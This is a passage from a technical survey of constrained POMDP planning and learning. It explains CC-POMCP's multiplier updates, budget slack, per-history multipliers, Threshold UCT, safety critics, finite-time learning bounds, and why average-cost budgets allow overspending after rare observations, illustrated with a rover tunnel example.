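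The convergence theorem in Lee and colleagues' paper deals with this by assuming a different schedule. The planner runs t simulations with λ fixed, updates λ, discards the tree and starts again with a larger t. The theorem also assumes that the error in the estimated cost is at most M·log t/t for some constant M. Under these assumptions, as t grows without bound, one of two things holds with probability 1:

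- the estimated cost is on the same side of the budget as the true cost, so λ moves in the right direction; or
- the true cost is already within M·log t/t of the budget.

Here the "true cost" is the cost of the optimal policy for the current λ. In the one-decision example, this cost is always 0 or 1, so it differs from the budget by at least 0.25. An estimate with an error below 0.25 therefore always moves λ in the right direction. If M were 10, about 220 simulations per update would be enough.

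The published algorithm updates λ after every simulation and keeps its tree, so the theorem strictly covers only a slower variant. The assumption about cost errors, which Lee and colleagues call mild, is also open to some doubt. The search concentrates on actions with a high scalarised value, and near the right multiplier two actions can have almost the same scalarised value but very different costs. At λ = 6.01, the risky and safe actions differ by 0.01 in scalarised value and by 1 in cost. If the agent faces that choice a few steps into the future and κ = 1, the search keeps returning to the slightly worse action until its exploration term falls to about 0.01, which takes more than 100,000 visits. Until then, the cost estimate at the root mixes the costs of the two actions. The error may still eventually shrink like log t/t, but M would have to be very large.

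### From a multiplier to a policy

At the exact multiplier, the risky action, the safe action and every mixture of the two tie, just as the bold and cautious plans did. A condition from linear programming identifies the right mixture: if the best multiplier is above zero, the best policy must use exactly its full budget. In the example, only a 25% chance of taking the risk does that.

CC-POMCP therefore collects all the actions that are roughly tied for the highest scalarised value and looks for probabilities that bring their average cost to ĉ. When two actions tie, one with cost C₁ below the budget and the other with cost C₂ above it, the probability of the costlier one is

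(ĉ − C₁) / (C₂ − C₁)

With several kinds of cost, the planner may be unable to match every budget exactly, so it solves a small linear program that minimises the mismatches, each weighted by its multiplier.

The planner also has to decide what counts as a tie, because noisy estimates are never exactly equal. It accepts an action if its scalarised value is within

ν · [√(log N(h, a)/N(h, a)) + √(log N(h, a*)/N(h, a*))]

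of the value of the best action a*, where ν is a setting that the user chooses. Suppose ν = 1 and the search has tried each action 100 times. The tolerance is then about 0.43, so any λ between about 5.6 and 6.4 leads to the correct 25% mixture. After 1,000 tries each, the tolerance is about 0.17. The tolerance has to shrink, since otherwise the planner would go on mixing in actions that are clearly worse, but λ has to approach 6 fast enough to stay inside it. If λ falls behind, the planner goes back to all-or-nothing choices.

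The planner seldom needs to choose actions at random. A constrained problem with finitely many states and K kinds of cost has an optimal policy that needs at most K randomisations in total. With one budget, the planner randomises between two actions in at most one state and chooses deterministically everywhere else.

CARL, a planner by Schmalz and Trevizan for problems in which the agent can see the full state, separates the two jobs completely. It first searches for the best multipliers with a similar update, then finds all the greedy policies that tie at those multipliers and combines them into an optimal random policy. It can identify the ties reliably because it computes values almost exactly, whereas CC-POMCP has to judge ties from samples. Schmalz and Trevizan report that CARL solved 1,264 of 1,290 benchmark problems, compared with 808 for the best earlier methods.

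### Why the budget needs some slack

The allowed range for λ runs from 0 to

(Rmax − Rmin) / (τ(1 − γ))

Rmax and Rmin are the largest and smallest rewards for a single step. τ > 0 is the margin of a strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose expected cost is at most ĉ − τ. The requirement that such a policy exists is known as Slater's condition. The bound comes from *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, by Lee, Jang and colleagues. The paper gives an example in which the budget is 100 and the lowest expected cost of any policy is 30, so τ can be as large as 70.

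The proof uses λ as a measure of how much the best achievable reward falls as the budget shrinks. Suppose we cut the budget by τ. The same λ gives an upper bound on the achievable reward that is lower by λτ, so the cut must reduce the best achievable reward by at least λτ. But some policy still fits within the smaller budget, and no two policies can differ in total reward by more than (Rmax − Rmin)/(1 − γ). So λτ can't exceed that amount, and λ is at most (Rmax − Rmin)/(τ(1 − γ)).

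The original proof in the CC-POMCP paper by Lee and colleagues assumed that rewards were never negative. A reviewer objected that many POMDPs have negative rewards, and the published version uses the difference Rmax − Rmin instead. This works because adding the same constant to every reward changes every policy's total by the same amount.

In the one-decision example, the safe action has zero cost, so τ = 0.25. There is no future to discount, so the bound is 6/0.25 = 24, four times the right multiplier. LightDark also has policies with almost zero cost, so τ is about 0.1. Its rewards span about 200 points and γ is 0.95, which gives a bound of 40,000. The bound is this large mostly because the factor 1/(1 − γ) allows for winning or losing 100 points at every step. The robot can do so only once, and if we use a range of 200 for its total reward, the same proof gives a bound of about 2,000.

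Setting this range requires knowing τ or a safe underestimate of it. Suppose the budget is 0.21 and there are two plans, one with reward 10 and cost 0.4 and one with reward 0 and cost 0.2. The right multiplier is 10/0.2 = 50. If a user assumes that the safest plan costs nothing, and so sets τ = 0.21, the upper limit for λ is 47.6. The multiplier rises to that limit and stays there, so the planner keeps preferring the plan that costs 0.4, nearly twice the budget, however long it searches. With the true margin of 0.01, the limit would be 1,000.

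If the budget is zero and costs are never negative, no policy can have an expected cost below the budget, so there is no positive τ and the formula gives no bound. A suitable multiplier may still exist. In the one-decision example with a budget of 0, any λ above 6 makes the agent play safe. With finitely many plans, some finite multiplier always achieves the best value.

With infinitely many plans, there may be no finite multiplier that meets the budget. Suppose the operator of a carbon dioxide site can choose any injection rate, and a rate with expected leakage cost c earns a reward of √c. With a budget of zero, the only permitted choice is c = 0. But at any multiplier λ of at least 0.5, the penalised reward √c − λc is highest at c = 1/(4λ²), which is 0.0025 at λ = 10 and 0.000025 at λ = 100. Raising the multiplier reduces the leakage but never eliminates it, because a small enough amount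 of leakage always adds more reward than penalty.

Jamgochian and colleagues set the budget in their carbon dioxide problem at 10⁻⁶, which technically satisfies Slater's condition if injecting nothing never causes a leak. The margin τ is then at most 10⁻⁶. Stocco and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 for this problem, so the bound would be 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.1), or ten million, even if the rewards for a single step varied by only one point.

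The right multiplier may be far smaller than that. In the √c example, it would be 500 for a budget of 10⁻⁶. But with a tiny budget, the search corrects a multiplier that is too high very slowly. When the estimated cost is zero, an update lowers λ by only αₙĉ, and if the budget is exactly zero, λ can never fall. With step sizes of 10/n and a budget of 10⁻⁶, a million updates with zero estimated cost would lower λ by about 0.00014 in total. An estimated cost of 0.1 at the hundredth update would raise it by 0.01, about seventy times as much.

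Most of the errors are therefore on the side of caution. Stocco and colleagues say that when no violation is acceptable, a single high multiplier is enough to guide the search safely. This holds if there is a safe action that the penalty can steer the agent towards, but the agent may lose a good deal of reward.

### Tests on small and large problems

Lee and colleagues first tested CC-POMCP on a toy problem from *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues. An agent starts in a good state and can either wait or cash in. Cashing in costs 1 and ends the task, and earns 1 only if the agent is still in the good state. Each time the agent waits, it has a 10% chance of leaving that state without observing the change. The budget is 0.95 and the discount factor is 0.9.

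Cashing in at once has a cost of 1, which is just over budget. The best deterministic policy is therefore to wait one step before cashing in. This reduces the discounted cost to 0.9, but the reward falls to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A randomised policy can cash in at once with probability 0.95 and never cash in otherwise, for a reward of 0.95 and a cost of exactly 0.95. The right multiplier is 1, at which cashing in immediately and never cashing in both have a scalarised value of zero.

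Lee and colleagues varied the number of simulations from about ten to 100,000 and found that CC-POMCP converged to the optimal randomised policy. They compared it with a simpler planner that maximises reward and forbids any action whose estimated cost is over the limit. That planner converged to waiting one step.

They then used Rocksample, in which a Mars rover has to find and collect good rocks on a grid and leave on the right-hand side. In their version, each use of the rock sensor costs 1, as does any action with a negative reward, and the budget is 1. They ran CC-POMCP with up to about a million simulations and gave CALP, an offline planner, ten minutes to compute a policy in advance. The table gives the average discounted costs. In the first column, Rocksample (5, 7) means a 5 × 5 grid with seven rocks.

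| Problem | Number of states | CC-POMCP | CALP | Forbidding costly actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rocksample (5, 7) | 3,201 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 12.74 |
| Rocksample (7, 8) | 12,544 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 13.92 |
| Rocksample (11, 11) | 247,808 | 0.09 | no result | 15.29 |
| Rocksample (15, 15) | 7,372,800 | 0.69 | no result | 16.27 |

The planner that forbids costly actions did by far the worst on cost. Early estimates put nearly every action over the limit, and when every action is forbidden, the planner picks one at random.

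On the smallest problem, CC-POMCP earned about as much reward as CALP once it had more than two seconds to search. On the next one, CALP failed to find a policy within the budget. On the two largest problems, CC-POMCP took at most a few seconds to find actions that met the budget, and its rewards tended to rise with more simulations.

These results show that the method scales, but they are weaker evidence that it finds the right multiplier. If the budget limits the reward, the best policy should use all of it, but CC-POMCP used only 9% in Rocksample (11, 11). Perhaps more sensing wasn't worth the time there, or the search was still too cautious. Parthasarathy and colleagues favour the second explanation. In their own Rocksample tests, the method stayed well below the cost limit and earned less reward as a result, and its costs varied greatly between runs. A reviewer of Lee and colleagues'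 paper called Rocksample surprisingly easy because learning about one rock reveals nothing about the others. The reviewer would have preferred a problem like oil exploration, where one test well gives information about the rest.

Lee and colleagues' test on the video game Pong, with the full state visible, is more informative about the multiplier. The agent incurred costs for moving its paddle away from the centre. In theory, the average cost should equal the budget when the budget limits the reward. With budgets of 100 and 50, the average costs were 99.88 and 49.95. With a budget of 30 the cost was 30.40, and with a budget of 20 it was 25.36, about a quarter too high. The agent won 21–0 without an effective limit but lost by a score of about 20–2 under the tightest budget.

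### Continuous actions and observations

CC-POMCP needs a manageable number of actions and observations, so it can't handle LightDark's continuous sensor readings. Two later algorithms, CPOMCPOW and CPFT-DPW, combine its multiplier with progressive widening of both actions and observations.

CPOMCPOW simulates one possible state at a time through the tree, while CPFT-DPW simulates a whole belief, represented by a set of sample states, and records the average reward and cost over the set. In LightDark, for example, the +10 opening has a 50% chance of landing above 12. A single simulated state has a cost of either 0 or 1 for that step, but an average over 100 sample states is usually between 0.4 and 0.6, so the multiplier responds to a much steadier signal. Simulating 100 states also takes roughly a hundred times as much computation per step.

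Limiting the number of actions makes the slack requirement stricter. The search can only choose among actions already in the tree, so those actions must include a low-cost policy, even if one exists elsewhere in the problem. If the first few sampled actions are all over budget, λ rises while the search has no low-cost action to switch to, and λ may be far too high by the time a good action is added.

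Both kinds of planner also depend on how the search passes costs back up the tree. CC-POMCP and the planner that Jamgochian and colleagues built on CPFT-DPW both pass the full simulated cost of each future to every node along its path, so the averages include the costs of actions that the search tried only to explore. Suppose that after a good opening move, the robot can continue at no cost or blunder at a cost of 1, and the search has tried the blunder in 10% of its simulations. Ignoring discounting, the opening move appears to cost 0.1, which is LightDark's entire budget, and the multiplier goes up in response, even though the planner would never choose the blunder in practice.

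A planner could instead back up only the cost of the lowest-cost continuation it has found. This excludes the cost of poor exploratory actions, but it can make the estimate too low. If two continuations both have a true cost of 0.1, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, the lower of the two estimates averages about 0.07. Using the minimum also assumes that the robot will take the lowest-cost continuation, when a higher-reward one may have a higher scalarised value. Unlike full averages, which tend to make an unfinished search too cautious, minimum costs tend to make it exceed the budget.

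## How far the budget can be exceeded when search or learning stops early

The convergence theorem for CC-POMCP does not bound how far the budget can be exceeded after a given number of queries, so the evidence on stopping search early comes mostly from experiments. For learning, there is now a bound that holds after finitely many updates, but it covers only the average over all the policies the learner tries.

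### One multiplier for the whole tree

CC-POMCP adjusts λ according to the estimated cost at the root, then uses the same λ to choose actions everywhere in the tree. Stocco and colleagues argue that this makes the search short-sighted. In their example, a cautious first action leads to a low reward. A bold first action leads to a second choice, where the agent can exceed the budget for a high reward or be careful and stay within it. They want the search to choose the bold action first and the careful one second, but a high λ leads it to the cautious plan and a low λ to the plan that exceeds the budget.

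To see how this can happen, suppose the budget is 1 and the plans have these rewards and costs:

| Plan | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bold, then careful | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Bold throughout | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The middle plan scores 6 − λ, while the other two average 7 − λ, so at least one of them always beats it.

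Whether this is a fault depends on the constraint. At λ = 3 the two extreme plans tie, and choosing between them by a fair coin toss gives an average reward of 7 and an expected cost of 1. If the limit applies only to expected cost from the start, the coin toss is the better plan. But its cost is 2 in half of all runs, while the middle plan's cost never exceeds 1.

If the middle plan earned 7.2, it would beat the coin toss, and any λ between 2.8 and 3.2 would select it, so one multiplier would be enough in the limit. A search that stopped before λ settled in that range could still have used most of its queries on the other two plans.

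### A separate multiplier for each history

Stocco and colleagues' remedy, recursive dual ascent, gives every history h in the tree its own multiplier λ(h). A new node starts with its parent's value. As a simulated future moves down the tree, the planner updates the remaining budget after each step, using the estimated cost, and passes it to the next node as ĉ_rem. On the way back up, it updates each multiplier:

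λ(h) ← max(0, λ(h) + α(Q_C(h, a) − ĉ_rem))

In the example, suppose all the cost comes at the last step and there is no discounting. After the bold first action, the remaining budget is 1. Being bold again costs 2, so the multiplier at that node rises until it passes 4, above which the careful option scores higher. The careful option costs exactly 1, so the multiplier then stops changing. Once the early results carry little weight in the averages, the bold first action has an estimated reward of 6 and an estimated cost of 1 at the root. It scores higher than the cautious plan as soon as the root's multiplier falls below 2.

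In LightDark, the new version used 63% of its 600,000 queries on the +5 opening, compared with 49% for the old version, and chose that opening 82% of the time, compared with 65%. The new version never opened with +10, while the old version did so 9% of the time. That move has an expected cost of 0.5, so it would account for about 0.045 of the old version's average cost of 0.092.

The table shows the results on all three test problems.

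| Problem | Budget | Average cost, shared multiplier | Average cost, separate multipliers | Runs over budget, shared | Runs over budget, separate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained Tiger | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 59% | 27% |
| Constrained LightDark | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 10% | 2% |
| Carbon dioxide storage | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 80% | 90% |

In Tiger and LightDark, both versions met the constraint on average cost. Separate multipliers made high-cost runs rarer, but in Tiger the average reward fell from −4.8 to −16.2 and the planner used only a third of its budget. In LightDark the rewards were 30.3 and 28.0, a difference well within the sampling error.

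The carbon storage result is weak evidence either way. There were only ten runs, the two versions differ by a single run, and with a budget of zero even a tiny leak counts as a violation.

*Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) targets high-cost runs more directly, in problems where the agent sees the full state. It keeps an adjustable multiplier but applies it to the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%.

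Stocco and colleagues claim no anytime guarantee for their method, and they warn that it may take longer to converge because each multiplier has to converge separately. Multipliers deeper in the search tree get very few updates. If progressive widening allows √N observation branches after N visits, an action with 10,000 visits has 100 branches with about 100 visits each. Even if the search always takes the same action at the next step, each of those 100 branches leads to only ten more, with about ten visits each. After ten updates, a multiplier may still be close to its initial value, which was copied from its parent.

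### Dividing the budget between outcomes

Two other groups have found related faults in CC-POMCP. Both designed their own planners mainly for problems in which the agent sees the full state, so their results only partly apply when the state is hidden.

*Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný et al., 2024) identifies an error in how CC-POMCP updates the budget after each real step. In the paper's example, the budget is 0.5, and an action with no cost leads with equal probability to a good state or a bad one. In the bad state, a cost of 1 is unavoidable. In the good state, the agent can earn reward by incurring some cost. CC-POMCP subtracts nothing for the first action, so the budget remains 0.5 in either state. The agent then incurs an expected cost of 0.5 in the good state and 1 in the bad one, for an overall expected cost of 0.75.

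The bad state alone contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the expected cost, which is the whole budget, so the allowance in the good state should have been zero. This error remains even when every cost estimate is exact, so more search would not help. Recursive dual ascent passes budgets down the tree by the same subtraction, so it has the same weakness.

Threshold UCT replaces the multiplier with a curve at each node showing the best reward the search has found for each level of expected cost. For each action, the planner combines the curves of the possible outcomes, weighting each curve by the outcome's probability. It then merges the curves of all the actions and discards any point that a mixture of others can beat. To act, it randomises between the actions at the corners of the curve just below and just above the budget, so that the expected cost equals the budget.

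The curve also gives the plan's expected cost in each outcome, which becomes the new budget when that outcome occurs. In the example, the good state gets a budget of 0 and the bad state gets a budget of 1.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the budget, then for any ε > 0, some number of simulations per decision keeps the expected cost within ε of the budget. This is another guarantee in the limit. The proof relies on the search returning to every possible history, but visits to a neglected action may grow only logarithmically with visits to its node. Ignoring constants, a million visits to a node mean about 14 visits to a neglected action, and about three to another neglected action below it.

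Their experiments test shorter searches. In the Avoid and SoftAvoid tasks, an agent collects gold in a maze with traps. In Manhattan, it drives through a model of New York traffic and chooses which maintenance requests to accept. The table gives the percentage of test configurations in which the average cost over 300 runs was within budget.

| Task | CC-POMCP, shortest search | CC-POMCP, longest search | Threshold UCT, shortest search | Threshold UCT, longest search |
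| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid, small mazes | 58% | 59% | 70% | 78% |
| Avoid, large mazes | 73% | 77% | 49% | 76% |
| SoftAvoid, small mazes | 92% | 92% | 97% | 96% |
| SoftAvoid, large mazes | 90% | 91% | 86% | 81% |
| Manhattan | 93% | 94% | 72% | 75% |

In the large Avoid mazes, stopping Threshold UCT after about 280 simulations instead of 1,000 cut its success rate from 76% to 49%. In the large SoftAvoid mazes, however, longer searches went over budget slightly more often, so more search doesn't always improve safety, at least over this range.

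CC-POMCP looks better than Threshold UCT on several of these rows mainly because it did very little. In Manhattan, it turned down almost every request and earned as little as a tenth of Threshold UCT's reward. Most of Threshold UCT's violations were small, and with the longest searches in Manhattan, its cost was reliably within 0.05 of the budget in every configuration.

With hidden states, an action's possible outcomes would be observations instead of states. If the real outcome is not yet in the tree, Threshold UCT updates the budget by subtracting the cost and dividing by the discount factor, much as CC-POMCP does. A continuous sensor almost never returns a reading already in the tree, so in a problem like LightDark, Threshold UCT would hardly ever use its better budget rule unless it grouped similar readings.

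### Estimating costs before the search starts

Parthasarathy and colleagues object that CC-POMCP uses many simulations to tune λ, and that its cost estimates are only as good as the fast, simplified model it searches with. Before acting, their planner, C-MCTS, trains a group of neural networks, called a safety critic, to predict the future cost of each action. The training data come from a detailed simulator that is too slow to use while acting. C-MCTS runs this simulator at many values of λ so that the data include states where the choice of action determines whether the plan stays within budget.

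C-MCTS needs no multiplier during the search. Before adding an action to the tree, it sums the cost along the path so far and the predicted future cost, and leaves the action out if the total exceeds the budget. This check applies from the first simulation, which makes short searches much more useful. On the Rocksample problem with a 7 × 7 grid, C-MCTS earned 11.0 with 1,024 simulations per decision, while CC-POMCP earned 9.8 with about a million. C-MCTS also exceeded the budget in fewer runs.

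A critic that underestimates costs is dangerous because a longer search can't correct it. When the critic's networks disagree by more than a set amount, C-MCTS ignores their prediction and keeps the action. With a strict limit on disagreement, it ignored most predictions and its average cost went over budget. A looser limit kept it within budget. It also went over budget when the training simulator greatly overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor, because the critic had learned to rely on inaccurate readings.

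In Rocksample, the planner doesn't know which rocks are good. C-MCTS gives it the current probability that each rock is good, as if these probabilities were part of a visible state. This works well when a belief is a short list of numbers, but it would be harder with a belief about the shape of an underground rock formation.

### Learning from a short window of history

So far the agent has had a simulator to plan with. In *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that has to learn from experience. To their knowledge, their bounds are the first to cover both lost reward and constraint violation after finitely many updates in a constrained POMDP with an unknown model.

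Without a model, the agent can't compute its belief, and its full history keeps growing. The algorithm therefore uses only the last l actions and l + 1 observations, and treats each possible window of these as a visible state.

This works if the effect of old information on the belief fades. Zaccaria and colleagues assume that when two agents with different beliefs take the same action and receive the same observation, the difference between their beliefs always shrinks to at most 1 − κ times its previous size, for some κ between 0 and 1. After l steps, events before the window can change the belief by at most (1 − κ)ˡ.

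An error of that size in the belief changes the predicted cost of a step by at most 2(1 − κ)ˡ, if costs lie between 0 and 1. The agent also mispredicts the next observation, which raises the possible error per step to 2(1 − κ)ˡ/(1 − γ). Adding up the discounted errors of all future steps gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the total error in a policy's expected cost is at most

δ(l) = 2(1 − κ)ˡ / (1 − γ)²

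With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 6.25 for l = 5 and about 0.2 for l = 10. No policy can have a total cost above 10 at this discount factor, so the bound is nearly useless at l = 5 but fairly informative at l = 10. But longer windows need much more memory, because the algorithm stores a separate rule for each full window. With five possible observations and four actions, there are 800,000 full windows at l = 4 and about 51 trillion at l = 10.

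The fading assumption also excludes problems with a fixed hidden fact, such as the shape of the rock at a carbon dioxide site. Suppose two operators put the chance of a fault at 1% and 2%, and a reading then triples the odds. Their estimates become 2.9% and 5.8%, so the gap between them grows.

### What the learning bound promises

The learning algorithm alternates between two small updates. It makes actions more likely if they have a high estimated value of reward minus λ times cost, then raises λ if the current policy is over budget and lowers it otherwise.

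Because the window model can understate costs by up to δ(l), the algorithm can aim for a tightened budget d below the real budget ĉ. After K updates, the average violation is at most

max(0, d − ĉ + δ(l)) + (a constant) × (estimation error) + (a constant)/√K

Setting d = ĉ − δ(l) makes the first term zero. The estimation error comes from evaluating policies on a limited number of trial runs. The last term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates.

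At least one policy must be strictly feasible under the tightened budget. If the safest policy's cost is ξ below the original budget, ξ must be greater than 2δ(l), because the window model may also overestimate that cost. With LightDark's budget of 0.1 and discount factor of 0.95, this would require a window of at least 14 steps, even at κ = 0.5.

Tightening also weakens the bound on reward, which contains the term 2δ(l)/((1 − γ)(ξ − 2δ(l))). With γ = 0.9, l = 10, κ = 0.5 and ξ = 1, the window error alone allows a loss of 6.8 out of a maximum reward of 10.

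Zaccaria and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 7 × 7 grid where an agent tries to reach a goal without entering unsafe cells. It can't see its position and receives only one of five noisy signals, such as "edge" or "near-hazard". The budget is 0.692. These are the averages over 10,000 updates, with exact values in the window model in place of estimates:

| Window length l | Average reward | Average cost above budget |
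| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.60 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.89 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.75 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.18 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.33 | 0.237 |

For comparison, a planner with the true model and full beliefs earned a reward of 3.43 at a cost of 0.684. The four-step window comes close to that reward, but its average cost is still about a third over budget.

These runs don't test the tightened guarantee, because κ was unknown and the algorithm used the original budget. In a separate test with l = 3, tightening reduced the cost, but the reward also fell.

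The theoretical bound is much looser than the measured results. With this problem's numbers and l = 3, the last term is about 362/√K. After 10,000 updates it is 3.6, which is five times the budget, and it would take about 13 million updates to fall to 0.1. The theorem also requires different step sizes from those in the main tests. When Zaccaria and colleagues used the theorem's step sizes, violations fell further but the reward improved far more slowly.

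When values are estimated from trial runs, the number of interactions needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the error allowed beyond what the window causes. This rate holds for a fixed window and under extra assumptions about how thoroughly the agent explores. Halving ε takes about 16 times as many interactions, and no number of interactions removes the error due to the window.

### Why the average doesn't protect any single policy

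A learner that makes 10,000 updates tries 10,000 policies. Suppose the bound guarantees that their average cost is at most 0.792, which is 0.1 above the gridworld's budget. A policy that spends all its time in unsafe cells has a cost of 10, so the guarantee would still hold if 792 of the policies did that and the rest had zero cost. In the version of the experiment that estimates values from experience, each policy acts in 64 runs before the next update, so those 792 policies would produce about 50,000 runs spent entirely in unsafe cells.

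A guarantee about the policies' average cost also applies to a single procedure that stores every policy and picks one at random before each run, because the procedure's expected cost equals that average. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that the policy picked for a given run may still violate the constraint badly.

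Using only the last policy is more practical, but the policies alternate between exceeding the budget and staying under it as λ changes, so the last one may exceed it. In a simulation in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), these oscillations left the last policy of a standard algorithm violating its constraint.

Lu and colleagues damp the swings by adding a small bonus for randomness to the reward, so that the best policy changes smoothly with λ. In the earlier one-decision example, the agent switched from always taking the risk to never taking it when λ passed 6. With a bonus of weight 0.1, it takes the risk with probability 1/(1 + e^((λ − 6)/0.1)). The probability is the correct 25% at λ = 6.11, and an error of 0.01 in λ changes it by only about two percentage points.

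The version that makes one policy update for each change in λ needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ updates, ignoring logarithms, for its last policy to be within ε of both the best reward and the constraint. This falls to 1/ε³·⁵ if learning starts from a good policy, found by first solving the problem accurately at the initial λ. Both results apply only to the last policy, so earlier policies can still be unsafe.

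A bound that covers the policies used during learning must not let cautious episodes cancel out unsafe ones. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) proved bounds without this cancellation for algorithms that solve a linear program in each episode. For algorithms that adjust a multiplier, which need less computation, it proved only weaker bounds that allow cancellation. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, obtained the stronger bounds with a multiplier by adding a quadratic penalty for violations. Their learner needs a strictly feasible policy from the start, and repeats it until its model of the world is accurate enough. They suggest that for a racing car that must stay on the track, this policy could be to drive very slowly.

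*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) aims to keep every policy safe during learning by adding a multiple of the logarithm of the unused budget to the reward. The logarithm falls without limit as the unused budget approaches zero, which pushes the policy away from the boundary. A large enough update could still cross it, so the step size needs careful control.

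All these stronger results assume the agent sees the full state. Zaccaria and colleagues name safe exploration with a guarantee for the final policy as a goal for future work on hidden states.

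## Why a budget on average cost allows overspending along the way

More search or training brings a policy closer to the best one that meets the constraint, but this helps only if the best one behaves acceptably. Ho and colleagues show that the best policy for a constrained POMDP may, after some observations, take actions that are expected to exceed the budget. Their example is small enough to solve by hand, so search errors don't cause the overspending.

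### The rover and the rocky tunnel

A rover has to get through a cave by tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, and driving over rocks damages the wheels, which incurs a cost of 10. The budget for expected cost is 5, and there is no discounting. As the rover approaches tunnel A, a sensor reports "rocky" or "clear" and is right 80% of the time.

The two reports are equally likely. After "rocky", the chance of rocks is 80%, so driving on has an expected cost of 8. After "clear", the chance is 20% and the expected cost is 2. A rover that takes tunnel A whatever the sensor reports therefore has an expected cost of (8 + 2)/2 = 5 at the start, which equals the budget. It earns 12. A rover that commits to tunnel B at the start also has a cost of 5 but earns only 10.

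The optimal policy is to take tunnel A whatever the report. In half of all runs, the rover gets the report "rocky" and drives on, even though it can calculate that this will cost 8 on average and could still switch to tunnel B and stay within budget. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". The operator who kept injecting carbon dioxide after a pressure warning was following the same kind of plan. Even a perfect planner would choose such a plan in the cave example, because the low cost after "clear" offsets the high cost after "rocky".

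A policy that chooses randomly between an over-budget plan and a cautious one can also overspend in some cases while meeting the budget on average. But the cave policy is not random, so banning random policies would not prevent its overspending. Ho and colleagues conclude that the problem definition is at fault and that a better algorithm for the same problem would behave the same way.

### Why replanning contradicts the plan

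When the report is "rocky", the rover has not yet incurred any cost, so its remaining budget is still 5. An online planner that replans at this point rejects tunnel A, whose expected cost is 8, and switches to tunnel B.

This avoids the violation, but the rover approached tunnel A only because the original plan was to drive through it in both cases. In Ho and colleagues' tests, the replanning rover earned 6.12 on average. That is about half of 12, which is about what it would earn if switching late earned nothing. Taking tunnel B from the start would have earned 10.

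*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) describes the same kind of contradiction for problems in which the agent sees the full state. In its example, a system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. Half the time, the system ends up in a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it reaches a choice between a region that pays $10 per step and has it in bad states at most 5% of the time, and one that pays $20 per step and has it in bad states 10% of the time. A planner at the start can't plan to choose the $20 region, because the average would be (20% + 10%)/2 = 15%. But a planner that starts at the choice would pick that region, since 10% is within the limit. The original plan is more cautious than the new one here, but bolder in the cave example.

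*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) resolves the contradiction by showing that the original plan is still optimal later on, but for a different limit. In Haviv's example, the unlucky half of the runs contributes 10 percentage points to the average. That leaves 2.5 points for the other half, so the limit is 5% once the system is in that half. The same reasoning gives the cave plan a limit of (5 − 0.5 × 2)/0.5 = 8 after "rocky", so a replanner that uses 5 is solving a different problem.

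Adjusting the limits makes the plan consistent, but the new limits can be absurd. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average. If this person doesn't win the lottery, saving leads to being broke 20% of the time. With a 1% chance of winning, the limit after a win becomes

30% + 10% × 99 = 1,020%

If a lottery player only has to keep average cost within a budget, the best policy after a win is to squander the winnings. Squandering is allowed because winning is so unlikely that even the most expensive way of life afterwards barely affects the average, not because the jackpot covers the expense. A constraint on average cost therefore gives the least protection after rare observations, and serious warnings are often rare.

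Other kinds of limit cause similar problems. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example with a limit on the variance of total cost. The first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second step costs 10, the total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the planner chooses a policy that incurs a cost of 20 on the second step whenever the first step cost 0. This makes the total always 20 and reduces the variance to zero, but adds 10 in unnecessary cost whenever the first step cost 0.

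For risk measures that can be built up one step at a time, such as expected cost, Chow and Pavone keep the original constraint and make the current limit part of the state. At each step, the planner chooses an action and a new limit for each possible outcome, and the new limits combined must fit within the old one. In the cave, the planner could set a limit of 8 after "rocky" and 2 after "clear". The rover's plan would then be consistent from step to step, but the rover would still drive into the rocks.

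### A limit after every observation

Ho and colleagues change the problem instead. Their recursively constrained POMDP has the same rewards, costs and budget, but the solution must be an admissible policy, which keeps W(h) + γᵗ V_C(b) within ĉ after every history it can reach. With W(h) as the expected cost so far, the limit on expected future cost is

V_C(b) ≤ d(h), where d(h) = (ĉ − W(h)) / γᵗ

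Each action adds γᵗC(b, a) to W(h) and 1 to t, so d(h) becomes (d(h) − C(b, a))/γ, which is the usual remaining-budget update. But this budget now applies separately after each observation. The rover has a remaining budget of 5 after either report, so it may enter tunnel A after "clear", when the expected cost is 2, but not after "rocky". It can't use the 3 left over after "clear" to enter the tunnel after "rocky".

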